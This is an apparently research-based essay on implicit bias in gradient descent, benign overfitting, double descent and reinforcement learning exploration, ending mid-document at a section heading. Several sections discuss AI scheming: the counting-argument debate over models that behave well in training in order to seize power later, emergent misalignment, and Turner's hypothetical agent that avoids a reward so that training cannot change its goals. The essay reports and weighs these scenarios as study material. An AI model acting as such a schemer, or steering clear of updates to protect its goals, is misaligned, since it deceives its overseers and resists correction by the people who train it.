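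Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example, whose input is (1, 2) and whose target is 5. The model outputs w₁ + 2w₂, so the loss is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Gradient descent reaches different points on this line from different starts:

| Start | End | Output for input (2, 4) | Output for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 10 | 1 |
| (4, −2) | (5, 0) | 10 | 5 |
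| (−96, 48) | (−95, 50) | 10 | −95 |

All three starts give an output of 0 on the training example, and the training loss then falls along exactly the same curve in each run.

The loss is ½e², where e is the error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, and its gradient is e times the training input, (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step from (0, 0) leads to (0.5, 1), the next to (0.75, 1.5), and each step halves the error. Since every step is a multiple of (1, 2), 2w₁ − w₂ never changes. It stays at 0 in the first run, 10 in the second and −240 in the third. The steps are also at right angles to the line of solutions, so each run ends at the point on the line closest to its start. From (0, 0), that is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of the weight vector.

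The same holds with many weights and many examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reports that a linear model trained on squared error ends at the zero-loss weights closest to its starting weights, and that the result extends to SGD. Training moves the weights only along combinations of the training inputs, so any component of the starting weights at right angles to all of those inputs stays unchanged, as the −95 in the table illustrates.

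### Other ways to be small

Two other update rules reach different solutions from (0, 0). The first uses only the sign of each slope and moves both weights by the same small amount. It reaches (5/3, 5/3), the solution whose largest weight is smallest. The second changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which is always w₂, and reaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. For the input (1, 0), the first model outputs about 1.67 and the second outputs 0, compared with 1 for the model found by gradient descent.

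Rewriting the model can have a similar effect. Suppose engineers replace each weight by p² − q² and train the p's and q's, starting them all at the same value α. The model initially outputs zero for every input, whatever α is, but the starting function alone doesn't determine which solution training reaches. Vardi reports that for a model of this kind, gradient flow tends to the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values as α shrinks to zero, and to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm as α grows. In the two-weight example, α = 0.1 leads to about (0.16, 2.42), and a very large α leads to about (1, 2).

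### When no setting attains the minimum

In classification, the model gives each input a score, and the sign of the score decides the class. Engineers usually train on a loss that shrinks roughly like e^(−m), where m is the size of the score, taken as positive if the class is correct and negative if it is wrong. If some weights classify every example correctly, doubling them lowers the loss further. The loss can therefore approach zero, but no finite weights reach it.

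Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. For a linear model, after t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. The weights therefore grow forever, but only their direction affects the classification, and the direction approaches that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the greatest distance to the nearest training example.

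A small case can be solved exactly. Let the training set be two examples of the positive class, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let the loss be e^(−2w₁) + e^(−w₂). Starting from (0, 0), gradient flow gives

w₁ = ½ log(1 + 4t), w₂ = log(1 + t)

At first w₁ grows twice as fast as w₂, because the first example is a longer input and has more influence on the gradient. But the first example's score soon becomes large, so its exponential term almost vanishes, and the second example, which is closer to the boundary, dominates the gradient. The ratio w₁/w₂ then falls from 2 toward ½, the ratio in ŵ = (½, 1). It is 0.65 at time 100 and still 0.55 at time one million, when the loss is about 0.00000125. Soudry and colleagues show that, in general, the loss falls like 1/t, while the gap between the direction and its limit shrinks only like 1/log t.

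The model classifies both training examples correctly from the first instant, but it puts the new input (1, −1) in the positive class until time 2 and in the negative class afterward. Stopping training at time 1 and stopping at time 100 would therefore produce two classifiers that are both perfect on the training data but disagree about this input.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10 images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the weights doubled, while the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

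In this theorem, unlike the result for squared error, the starting point has no effect on the direction the solution approaches as training time goes to infinity. But Vardi describes a study of certain simple networks in which the starting point still played a crucial role if training stopped at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰. The maximum-margin result also fails for losses that shrink too slowly as the score grows, as Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

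A forecaster using argmax reasoning could get the limit right here by asking which weights score best for their size, because among all weights of a given large norm, those with the lowest loss point almost exactly in the maximum-margin direction. Hubinger's suggestion of asking what the training method's own biases favor also works for linear models, because researchers know what the bias is, but they don't know it for most networks.

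### Deeper models

Matrix factorization is a standard test case. Engineers know some entries of a table, write the table as a product of two matrices, and train both matrices to match the known entries. Suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second is 2 and a missing number. Any value for the missing number gives zero loss. Filling in 4 makes the second row a multiple of the first, so the table has rank one, the lowest possible. Filling in 1 gives the table the smallest possible nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which measures its overall size. That norm is 4, compared with 5 when the entry is 4.

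According to Vardi, researchers first conjectured that gradient flow from a very small initialization minimizes the nuclear norm. Others later refuted this, and the evidence now suggests that the flow behaves more like a search that starts at the lowest rank and raises it only as needed. Nobody has found a formula for a quantity that the flow minimizes. For a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error, researchers proved that no informative formula of this kind exists, though the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible.

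More is known about classification. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) study networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network with L layers has this property if it has no bias terms, which are constants often added to each neuron's input. To compare networks whose weights differ in size, Lyu and Li divide the smallest correct-side score on the training set by the L-th power of the weights' norm. They prove that a smoothed version of this ratio, the normalized margin, never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is on the correct side.

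They don't prove that the margin reaches its largest possible value. The limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for the problem of maximizing the margin, which is like reaching a stationary point that may not be the best one. So even as the loss approaches its lowest possible value, the margin may get stuck at a stationary point below its maximum.

Networks with residual connections generally lack the scaling property, and Vardi calls them poorly understood. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have such connections, so theorists study simplified versions. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) uses a transformer whose output is linear in the trained weights, so the theorem by Soudry and colleagues applies directly. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a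 transformer's input counts. In a minimal model that must find a matching item and copy from it, gradient descent on squared error made the weights grow without limit, even when finite solutions may have existed. The weights aligned with a maximum-margin separator, and attention concentrated on the true match. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes a related tendency for gradient flow to concentrate attention on a few items, even when a more even spread would represent the same predictor.

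### Step size and Adam

The learning rate η affects where gradient descent can settle as well as how fast it trains. Gradient descent can settle stably at a minimum only if the sharpness, the fastest rate at which the slope changes there, is at most 2/η. For the earlier loss (vw − 1)², the sharpness at a minimum is 2(v² + w²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

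These two minima compute the same function, so Vardi warns that we may learn little about a network's behavior from a preference for flat minima. But he also cites a simple network where the preference does matter, with small steps leading to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm and large steps to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain what happens once the sharpness reaches this limit. The weights start to bounce from side to side across a narrow valley. The bounces themselves cancel out on average, but they leave behind a small force toward flatter ground:

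dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

S is the sharpness, and σ² is the variance of the bounces, which is just large enough to hold S at 2/η. In effect, gradient descent follows the slope while staying inside the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. A higher learning rate makes it move faster in a smaller region. In one experiment, a small vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01 reached the limit of 2/η = 200 around step 2,900. From then on, this averaged path stayed close to the real weights, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away. The derivation is informal and covers only training on the full dataset at every step. Its predictions also get worse at high learning rates.

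Most engineers train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients. When Adam uses the full dataset at every step, it behaves much like the sign rule that led to (5/3, 5/3). In linear classification, it then reaches the separator that maximizes the margin measured by the largest weight instead of the Euclidean norm. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that this can change when Adam uses one example at a time. On some datasets it reaches the ordinary maximum-margin separator, and in general its limit depends on the data. SGD, by contrast, has the same limit at every batch size.

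Baek and colleagues also point to a tiny constant that engineers add to Adam's denominator for numerical stability, though they leave it out of their own analysis. As training continues, the gradients shrink toward zero until this constant dominates the denominator, and Adam eventually converges to the ordinary maximum-margin separator. Even in linear classification, such details determine which separator training finds, but few arguments about AI risk or AI safety go into this much detail about the optimizer.

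### Whether the bias protects against harmful solutions

Critics of argmax reasoning can build an optimistic argument on these results. Vardi writes that most zero-loss solutions generalize badly, yet gradient methods seem to find the ones that generalize well. Some researchers attribute this to the larger volume of parameter space those solutions occupy, rather than to the path training takes. A network that does its job in training and pursues some other goal elsewhere is only one of many zero-loss solutions. If nothing in the data requires the other goal, it is hard to see why training would produce it. In the two-weight example, training from (0, 0) never moves the weights at right angles to the data. It is also somewhat encouraging that when Lyu and Li trained image classifiers for longer, the margins grew and it took larger changes to an image to alter the network's answer.

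This is a good reply to anyone who describes a harmful optimum without explaining why training would find that one. But it doesn't show that the solution training does find is safe.

According to the theorems, gradient descent favors solutions with small norms or large margins, and neither property is the same as what the designers want. Suppose the two inputs in the first example describe a loan applicant, and the designers want the model to rely on the first. In the solution (1, 2), the first input contributes 1 to the output and the second contributes 4. If the engineers had recorded the second input in units twice as large, its value would have been 1, and gradient descent from zero would have reached (2.5, 2.5), with equal contributions. Changing the units changes the solution, even though the designers still want the model to rely on the first input. Researchers who study shortcut learning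 report that networks often rely on whichever feature is simplest to use. A large margin doesn't help with wrong labels either, since a network that fits every label with a wide margin fits the wrong ones too.

The bias also has known unwanted effects. Vardi notes that gradient methods tend to find networks that tiny changes to the input can fool, even when more robust networks exist. Researchers have also used the result about homogeneous networks to reconstruct training examples from a trained network's weights, which threatens privacy.

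The optimistic argument also assumes that training starts with weights near zero. Fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained weights, which already encode a lot about deception, manipulation and crime. To the extent that fine-tuning resembles the linear case, it doesn't change parts of the weights that don't affect the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples, so it could preserve a harmful tendency as easily as a helpful one.

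Experiments on emergent misalignment test the optimistic argument more directly. Researchers fine-tune a model on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, and it starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A model could in principle fit the same data by misbehaving only in that area. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training toward this narrow solution by changing the learning rate. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using schedules that lowered the rate smoothly, restarted it or cycled it up and down. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on general questions than the other. The differences they found were small once they evaluated the runs on larger samples. They also cite earlier work that used measures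 of efficiency and stability and found the broad solution much easier to reach than the narrow one.

In this case, the bias favored the more harmful of two ways to fit the data. The experiment used one model and one dataset and varied only the learning-rate schedule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum. The training answers were themselves harmful, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary data would produce broad misbehavior. An optimist could argue that the same tendency to generalize broadly would help when the training answers are good.

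That argument requires showing that good behavior on the training examples extends to very different situations, and none of the theorems about norms and margins addresses this. The dependence on the starting point may be more useful to engineers, because they can change the starting point. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, which found that alignment-related tendencies established in pretraining continue to influence a model's behavior.

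## Exact fitting without extreme behavior

If some training labels are wrong, a network with zero training loss has reproduced those errors too. Statisticians long expected such a model to predict badly on new data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a textbook that treats zero training error as a sign of overfitting.

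Polynomials show why people believed this. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere, and the training set has eleven points, at the whole numbers from x = 0 to x = 10. Every label is 0 except the one at x = 5, which is mistakenly 1. Only one polynomial of degree 10 or less passes through all eleven points. Its value is about 4.9 at x = 0.5, although the labels on both sides are 0, and −462 at x = 11.

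Joining the same points with straight lines also fits every label, giving zero training loss, but this curve does not swing wildly like the other one. Its only error is a bump between x = 4 and x = 6.

The usual advice was to choose a model of moderate size, because one with too few parameters misses the pattern in the data and one with too many fits the noise. Error on new data was therefore expected to fall and then rise as models grew.

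### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Each model computed N fixed, random features of an image, and training adjusted only the coefficients that combine them. When many sets of coefficients fitted the images exactly, the researchers took the one with the smallest norm. As N grew to 10,000, the error on new images first fell and then rose, as expected. At N = 10,000 the model had just enough features to fit the training images exactly, and its classifications of new images were useless. With more features the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum, and a model with infinitely many features did best. They called this pattern double descent.

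They saw a similar curve in an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images in ten classes. The network could fit the data exactly once it had about 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons. That is one parameter for each pairing of an image with a class.

Their explanation is that at the threshold, there is almost only one way to fit the data exactly, and it may require huge coefficients. A larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, some of them with small coefficients. When they fitted ten points on a line using 40 random features, the norm of the coefficients (adjusted for the number of features) was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159, and the curve was visibly smoother. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, even a polynomial of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent passes through every training point and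 stays close to the true curve.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern networks. They gave 15% of the training images in CIFAR-10 a random wrong label and trained ResNet18 classifiers of different widths for 4,000 epochs. The error on new images peaked near the width at which a network could just fit its training set, then fell as networks got wider. Adding wrong labels made the peak higher, but on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a peak appeared even without added wrong labels.

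"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. Error on new data can peak when this number is close to the number of examples in the training set. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run, with its error on new data falling, rising and falling again. Adding data can also move a model into the peak. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000.

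A model with more parameters isn't necessarily more complex in the sense that matters for prediction. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on new data, and finds that this number falls as networks grow beyond the size needed to fit the training data exactly. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), larger models can also be easier to compress than smaller ones that fit the training data about equally well.

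Engineers who train language models rarely see the peak. *Deep double descent*, OpenAI's summary of research by Nakkiran and colleagues, states that double descent appears when models are trained without early stopping or regularization. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. Those models also often can't fit all their training text exactly, as with Chinchilla, so we can learn little about them from the second descent.

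### Where the noise goes

A linear model can show how a wrong label does so little damage. Suppose the right answer is always 20, but one of 100 training labels is 30. Each example has a strong input equal to 1 and its own weak input, which is 0.1 in that example and zero in the other 99. Gradient descent starting from zero weights fits every label exactly, including the wrong one, with the smallest-norm weights that can do so. The strong input gets a weight of about 20.1, and the mislabeled example's weak input gets a weight of about 99. A new example usually has a weak input that was zero throughout training, so that input's weight is still zero and the model predicts about 20.1.

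This requires a large supply of weak inputs. If there were only 1,000 and each new example had one chosen at random, one new example in ten would share its weak input with a training example, and one in a thousand would get the answer 30.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when noise is absorbed like this in general. Let λ₁ be the variance of the inputs in the direction where they vary most, λ₂ the variance in the next direction, and so on. After setting aside the k strongest directions, define two effective ranks for the rest:

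r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If p directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal p. If the variances are unequal, the ranks are smaller, because a few directions dominate. Now let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant. Up to constant factors, noise with variance σ² adds this much to the expected squared error on new data:

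σ² (k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

The fraction k\*/n is the usual error from estimating k\* strong weights from n noisy examples. The other fraction compares the number of examples with the number of weak directions available to absorb their noise, like the 100 out of 1,000 above. Bartlett and colleagues also require r₀ to be small compared with n, because otherwise the weak directions can absorb much of the real pattern along with the noise.

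For example, suppose n is 1,000, b is 2, and the data have 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.0001. Then k\* is 10 and the two fractions are 0.01 each, so only about 2% of the noise variance carries over to new predictions, up to the constants. With 2,000 low-variance directions instead of 100,000, the second fraction would be 0.5.

The condition is hard to meet if the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances. It holds when the kth largest variance is proportional to 1/(k log²(k+1)), but not when it is proportional to 1/k^1.1, which shrinks too fast. The condition is much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because the features violate one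 of its assumptions.

Recent work has tested how fragile the condition is. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) shows that changing the variances in some directions can't by itself make benign overfitting harmful unless the number of changed directions grows in proportion to n. Some other update rules produce exact fits that are smallest by a measure other than the Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies such fits, for which the result can depend heavily on whether the inputs follow a bell curve.

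### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) argues that overfitting in most real networks is worse than benign. The paper classifies methods by what happens to the error on new data as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, if the model ends up no better than random guessing. Anything in between is tempered.

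They derived all three outcomes for kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, as an infinitely wide network trained on squared error does. If the kernel's eigenvalues shrink like i^(−α), with α above 1, the test error approaches ασ² as the training set grows. Noise in the test labels, which no model could predict, accounts for σ² of that error, so overfitting adds (α − 1)σ². For infinitely wide ReLU networks on d-dimensional data, α is 1 + 1/d, so with d = 10 overfitting would add a tenth of the noise variance. A Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues shrink much faster, overfits catastrophically. The derivation uses approximations from physics that aren't fully rigorous, but the experiments matched it closely.

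Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. Networks that fitted every label kept making mistakes on correctly labeled test images, however large the training set. Their error rate roughly matched the share of flipped labels, so flipping 10% of the labels led to about 10% errors. In a similar experiment with images of digits, networks that stopped training early came much closer to zero error. These results suggest that early stopping helps even networks that can easily fit noisy labels, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues had concluded that it helps only networks that can barely fit their data.

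The datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly or catastrophically in other settings. Theory doesn't settle this either, because almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks assumes that the data have many more dimensions than examples, as *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out. The tempered result is still good news for the dispute over argmax reasoning, because these networks reach the lowest possible training error and the damage is roughly proportional to the mistakes in the data.

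### Fragile to chosen changes

A model can be accurate on new data and still be easy to fool. In the example with 100 labels, an attacker could take any new data point and add 0.1 to the weak input of the mislabeled example. The model's answer would jump from 20.1 to 30.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this happens generally in linear regression. If an attacker may change an input by a distance of up to δ, the expected squared error under attack is at least

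δ² × (expected squared norm of the weights) + (ordinary error)

Fitting noise through weak inputs requires large weights, and more noisy examples require more large weights. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, and with noise that isn't too small, the ordinary error approaches zero as the training set grows, while the error under attack grows without limit, even if the true function is robust. Without noise, fitting the data exactly leaves the model robust, so the noise causes the fragility.

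Hao and Zhang also show that, under further conditions, no strength of ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights, makes error small both with and without an attack. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that a linear classifier trained on attacked examples can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible error, with or without an attack, as long as the attacks are moderate.

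### Counting functions and counting schemers

The failure of the old prediction about overfitting was later used in an argument about AI risk. Joe Carlsmith had discussed a "counting argument" in a report on scheming, in which a model behaves well in training as a means to power. According to this argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, while a schemer could score well with almost any long-term goal. More goals therefore produce high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to find a schemer.

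Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. The researchers who ran the experiment trained the network on only 992 problems. A function that gets these right can answer the other 99,999,008 in any way. A randomly chosen function of this kind would get about 5,000 of the others right, and the chance of its getting more than half of them right is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 184 million. Yet networks trained on the 992 problems do generalize to new ones.

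Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained image classifiers to fail on new images. These networks were almost perfect on the training set and close to chance on the test set. They were often close to good networks in parameter space. Ordinary SGD could have ended at a bad solution like these, but it produced a network with 98.5% test accuracy.

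Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give every possibility the same probability when they have no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the center along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint.

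After seeing a draft, Carlsmith answered that he finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument more compelling. On this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think training would avoid it. He concedes that this isn't very principled. Belrose and Pope respond that one could say the same about overfitting. But Carlsmith's version allows for further reasons, and good results on held-out data are a very strong reason to think a model hasn't overfit. They are much weaker evidence against scheming, because a capable schemer would do well on held-out data too.

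Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the programs or weight settings that produce them. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and simple functions have more such settings. For example, an arbitrary table of answers to the 100 million addition problems takes about 179 megabytes to write down, while a program that adds takes only a few lines. In a long program that adds, almost all the bits outside those few lines can be anything, so vastly more long programs add correctly than reproduce any particular random table. Counting programs or weight settings can therefore predict that networks generalize.

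This makes counting defensible in principle, but it doesn't show that the new count favors schemers. One commenter argued that most simple goals still differ from what people want, and that a capable model with any of them would have a reason to behave well in training. Another asked what counting adds once goals are weighted by simplicity, and cited an agent in a video game that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in about two percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those episodes. The first commenter could reply that such an agent is far too simple to scheme. The disagreement is then about which goals training favors in a much more capable model, which we can't learn from the coin experiment.

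*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle view. Its author grants in the comments that a count provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how engineers train these systems, and compares this to biology. Of all the possible genomes for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably very few produce legs, but evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs because it selected for legs.

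One can also object that people had to work to overcome overfitting. Engineers tried many architectures, starting weights and training methods, tested them on held-out data, and kept the ones that generalized. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning must favor the generalizations people want because "otherwise, it wouldn't be economically useful", but this is partly because engineers discarded the methods that didn't. Belrose and Pope could answer that the tendency doesn't require much tuning, since Belkin and colleagues observed that simply training a large network to zero loss often works well. But to the extent that engineers did rely on trial and error, they needed a test that exposed failures, and they don't yet have an equally reliable one for scheming.

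### How closely overfitting resembles the feared failures

Overfitting research mostly measures average error, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose the earlier model had a million weak inputs and each new example came with one of them, chosen at random. The model would then wrongly answer 30 on one new example in a million. This adds only about 0.0001 to the average squared error, but a system that answers ten million questions a day would get about ten of them wrong. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes a related effect, in which replacing a single training example noticeably changes a model but hardly affects its average error. A schemer that cooperated except when it had a good chance of seizing power could also have a very low average error. The addition network's success rules out functions that fail on most problems,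 which is much weaker than ruling out functions that fail on a few important ones.

The theorems also assume that the errors in the labels aren't consistently too high or too low. In the setup of Bartlett and colleagues, the errors average to zero for any given input, so they tend to cancel out. If all 100 labels in the example were 2 too high, the model would predict about 22 for every new input, and more data wouldn't help. The model would still be nearly perfect by the theorem's measure, which compares it with the best possible predictor of the labels. A training objective can have the same kind of consistent error. If human raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, a model that generalizes well will learn this preference and apply it to new questions.

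Finally, these results concern new examples drawn from the same source as the training data, without regard to the model's predictions. But an agent's actions influence what it encounters next, and a planner that uses a model to score its options will look for the highest score. Suppose a million options, each with a different weak input, are all worth 20, but the model values one of them at 30, more than any other. A planner that chooses at random will almost certainly pick a different option, while one that chooses the highest predicted value will always pick the overvalued one, even though the model's average error is the same in both cases.

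Belrose and Pope discuss a similar system, a hospital planner that generates N possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect a very large N to produce plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. They don't expect it to produce a plan to hack the classifier or blackmail the hospital's administrator, since nothing in the training data would lead the classifier to give such plans an extreme score. That is a reasonable argument against expecting this planner to scheme, but with a very large N it would still fail to produce a plan that treats the patient.

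## Why reinforcement learning has no comparable reachable optimum

The convergence proofs for supervised training don't apply to reinforcement learning, because the agent's behavior determines what data it collects. Training can still improve a policy greatly, but engineers rarely have good reason to believe it has found the best one.

### The objective and its gradient

A trajectory τ is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game from the first move to the last. Let R(τ) be its total reward and P_θ(τ) its probability under a policy with parameters θ. The objective is the expected reward:

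J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

Since the gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P,

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ) ∇ log P_θ(τ)

This sum has too many possible trajectories to compute directly, but it is an average over the policy's attempts, so engineers can estimate it by running the policy and averaging R(τ) ∇ log P_θ(τ) over the sampled trajectories. The environment's contribution to P_θ(τ) doesn't depend on θ, so only the probabilities of the policy's actions contribute to the gradient. The REINFORCE update rule comes from this estimate.

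Unlike a supervised loss, this formula weights each trajectory by its probability under the policy. A trajectory that the policy never produces therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, however large its reward.

The data also change as training proceeds. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner described this for DQN, a method that learns to estimate the value of each action from a store of past experience. The loss depends on the stored experience, which depends on how the agent behaved, which depends on earlier updates. The function being minimized therefore changes during training, whereas a network with a fixed training set minimizes the same function throughout.

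Engineers often don't know the best possible score either. A squared error can't be below zero, so someone who sees it reach zero knows that training has finished. But if an agent's average score in a video game levels off at 2,000 points, the agent may have found the best policy, or it may never have tried the move that leads to 50,000. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues point out in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) that the gradient can be tiny in either case. Some tasks have a known maximum, such as math problems with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Engineers then know how far short the model falls, but not whether more training would help.

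### A maze with two fruits

Turner's imaginary agent, which avoids a maze with a blueberry in it, shows how serious the exploration problem can be. A raspberry earns it a reward of 1 and the blueberry would earn 100. Reduce this to a single choice, in which the agent goes for the blueberry with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and suppose that p starts at one in a million. The expected gradient is

dJ/dθ = (100 − 1) p(1 − p) ≈ 0.0001

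Individual runs don't follow this average. The agent takes a million attempts, on average, to first try the blueberry, and more than a third of runs with a million attempts won't include one. Until then, REINFORCE moves θ very slightly in the wrong direction, because each raspberry's reward makes the agent more likely to choose raspberries. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first blueberry then raises θ by about 10, and p jumps from one in a million to about 2%. The agent will probably try the blueberry again within about 50 attempts, and will soon choose almost nothing else.

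Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in finding the blueberry once, and how hard that is depends on details that don't affect which policy is best. Suppose the maze has three junctions and the agent has a 1% chance of taking the correct turn at each, so its chance of reaching the blueberry is one in a million per attempt. If engineers add a small reward for each correct turn, the agent can find the first turn in about 100 attempts, learn it, find the second in about 100 more, and so on. The best policy is the same with or without these small rewards. A forecaster who knows only which policy scores best would therefore make the same prediction in both cases, and would be wrong about most runs of realistic length in one of them.

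For the same reason, mistakes in the reward don't affect training if they concern outputs that the policy essentially never produces. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) object to the usual measures of a proxy reward's quality, such as how often it ranks answers correctly, because these count every error as harmful. They analyze which outputs gain probability under a policy gradient and sort errors by their effects.

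A hypothetical example shows how an error in the reward model could help. Suppose that a correct answer should receive a reward of 1 and a half-right answer 0.5, and that the model soon gives half-right answers almost every time. The reward for a correct answer is then only about 0.5 above the average. If the reward model had wrongly given half-right answers 0, the average would have stayed near zero, and the reward for a correct answer would have been nearly 1 above it. Training would then have reinforced each correct answer about twice as strongly.

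### Whether a clever agent would avoid the blueberry

Turner also argued that a smart agent might stay out of the maze on purpose. It could foresee that eating the blueberry would bring a large reward, and that the resulting update would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. Since it currently wants raspberries, it would choose not to go in. It would then have zero chance of trying the blueberry, so there would be no gradient toward blueberries.

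Steve Byrnes thought that early on, while completing the task and getting reward still coincide, an agent might come to like completing the task, and later become aware enough of its situation to avoid experiences that would change what it likes.

Jacob Cannell, another commenter, replied that Turner had imagined a "bizarre combination" of abilities. He argued that an agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it must already predict the blueberry's reward, and that any sensible planner that predicts a higher reward will pursue it. He bet that EfficientZero, a reinforcement learner that plans with a learned model of its environment, would take the blueberry in a situation like this, but he didn't report testing it.

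Turner answered that long before anyone knew about the brain's reward circuitry, people noticed that indulging a vice makes one want to indulge it again, and avoided vices for that reason. He said he only meant to describe one way that training could miss the global maximum, and that he wasn't sure when, quantitatively, an agent would behave like this. Another commenter defended him by noting that efficient planners also rely on learned estimates of how promising a situation is, and that these can fail to match the reward. Cannell accepted that this can happen, but argued that EfficientZero's planning and updates would correct the estimates in a case like the blueberry.

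Cannell is probably right about EfficientZero, provided that its model can predict the blueberry's reward. Its programmers wrote the code that ranks plans by predicted reward, so a preference for raspberries would not separately affect its choice. But its predictions come from experience. If it has never found a blueberry or anything similar, its model has no basis for predicting a reward of 100, and it faces the same exploration problem as REINFORCE. A language model might be able to predict the reward without that experience, because its training data could include text about blueberries. But it has no built-in rule for ranking plans by reward, so whether it would go into the maze depends on its goals, which is Turner's motive objection again.

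### What the convergence theorems require

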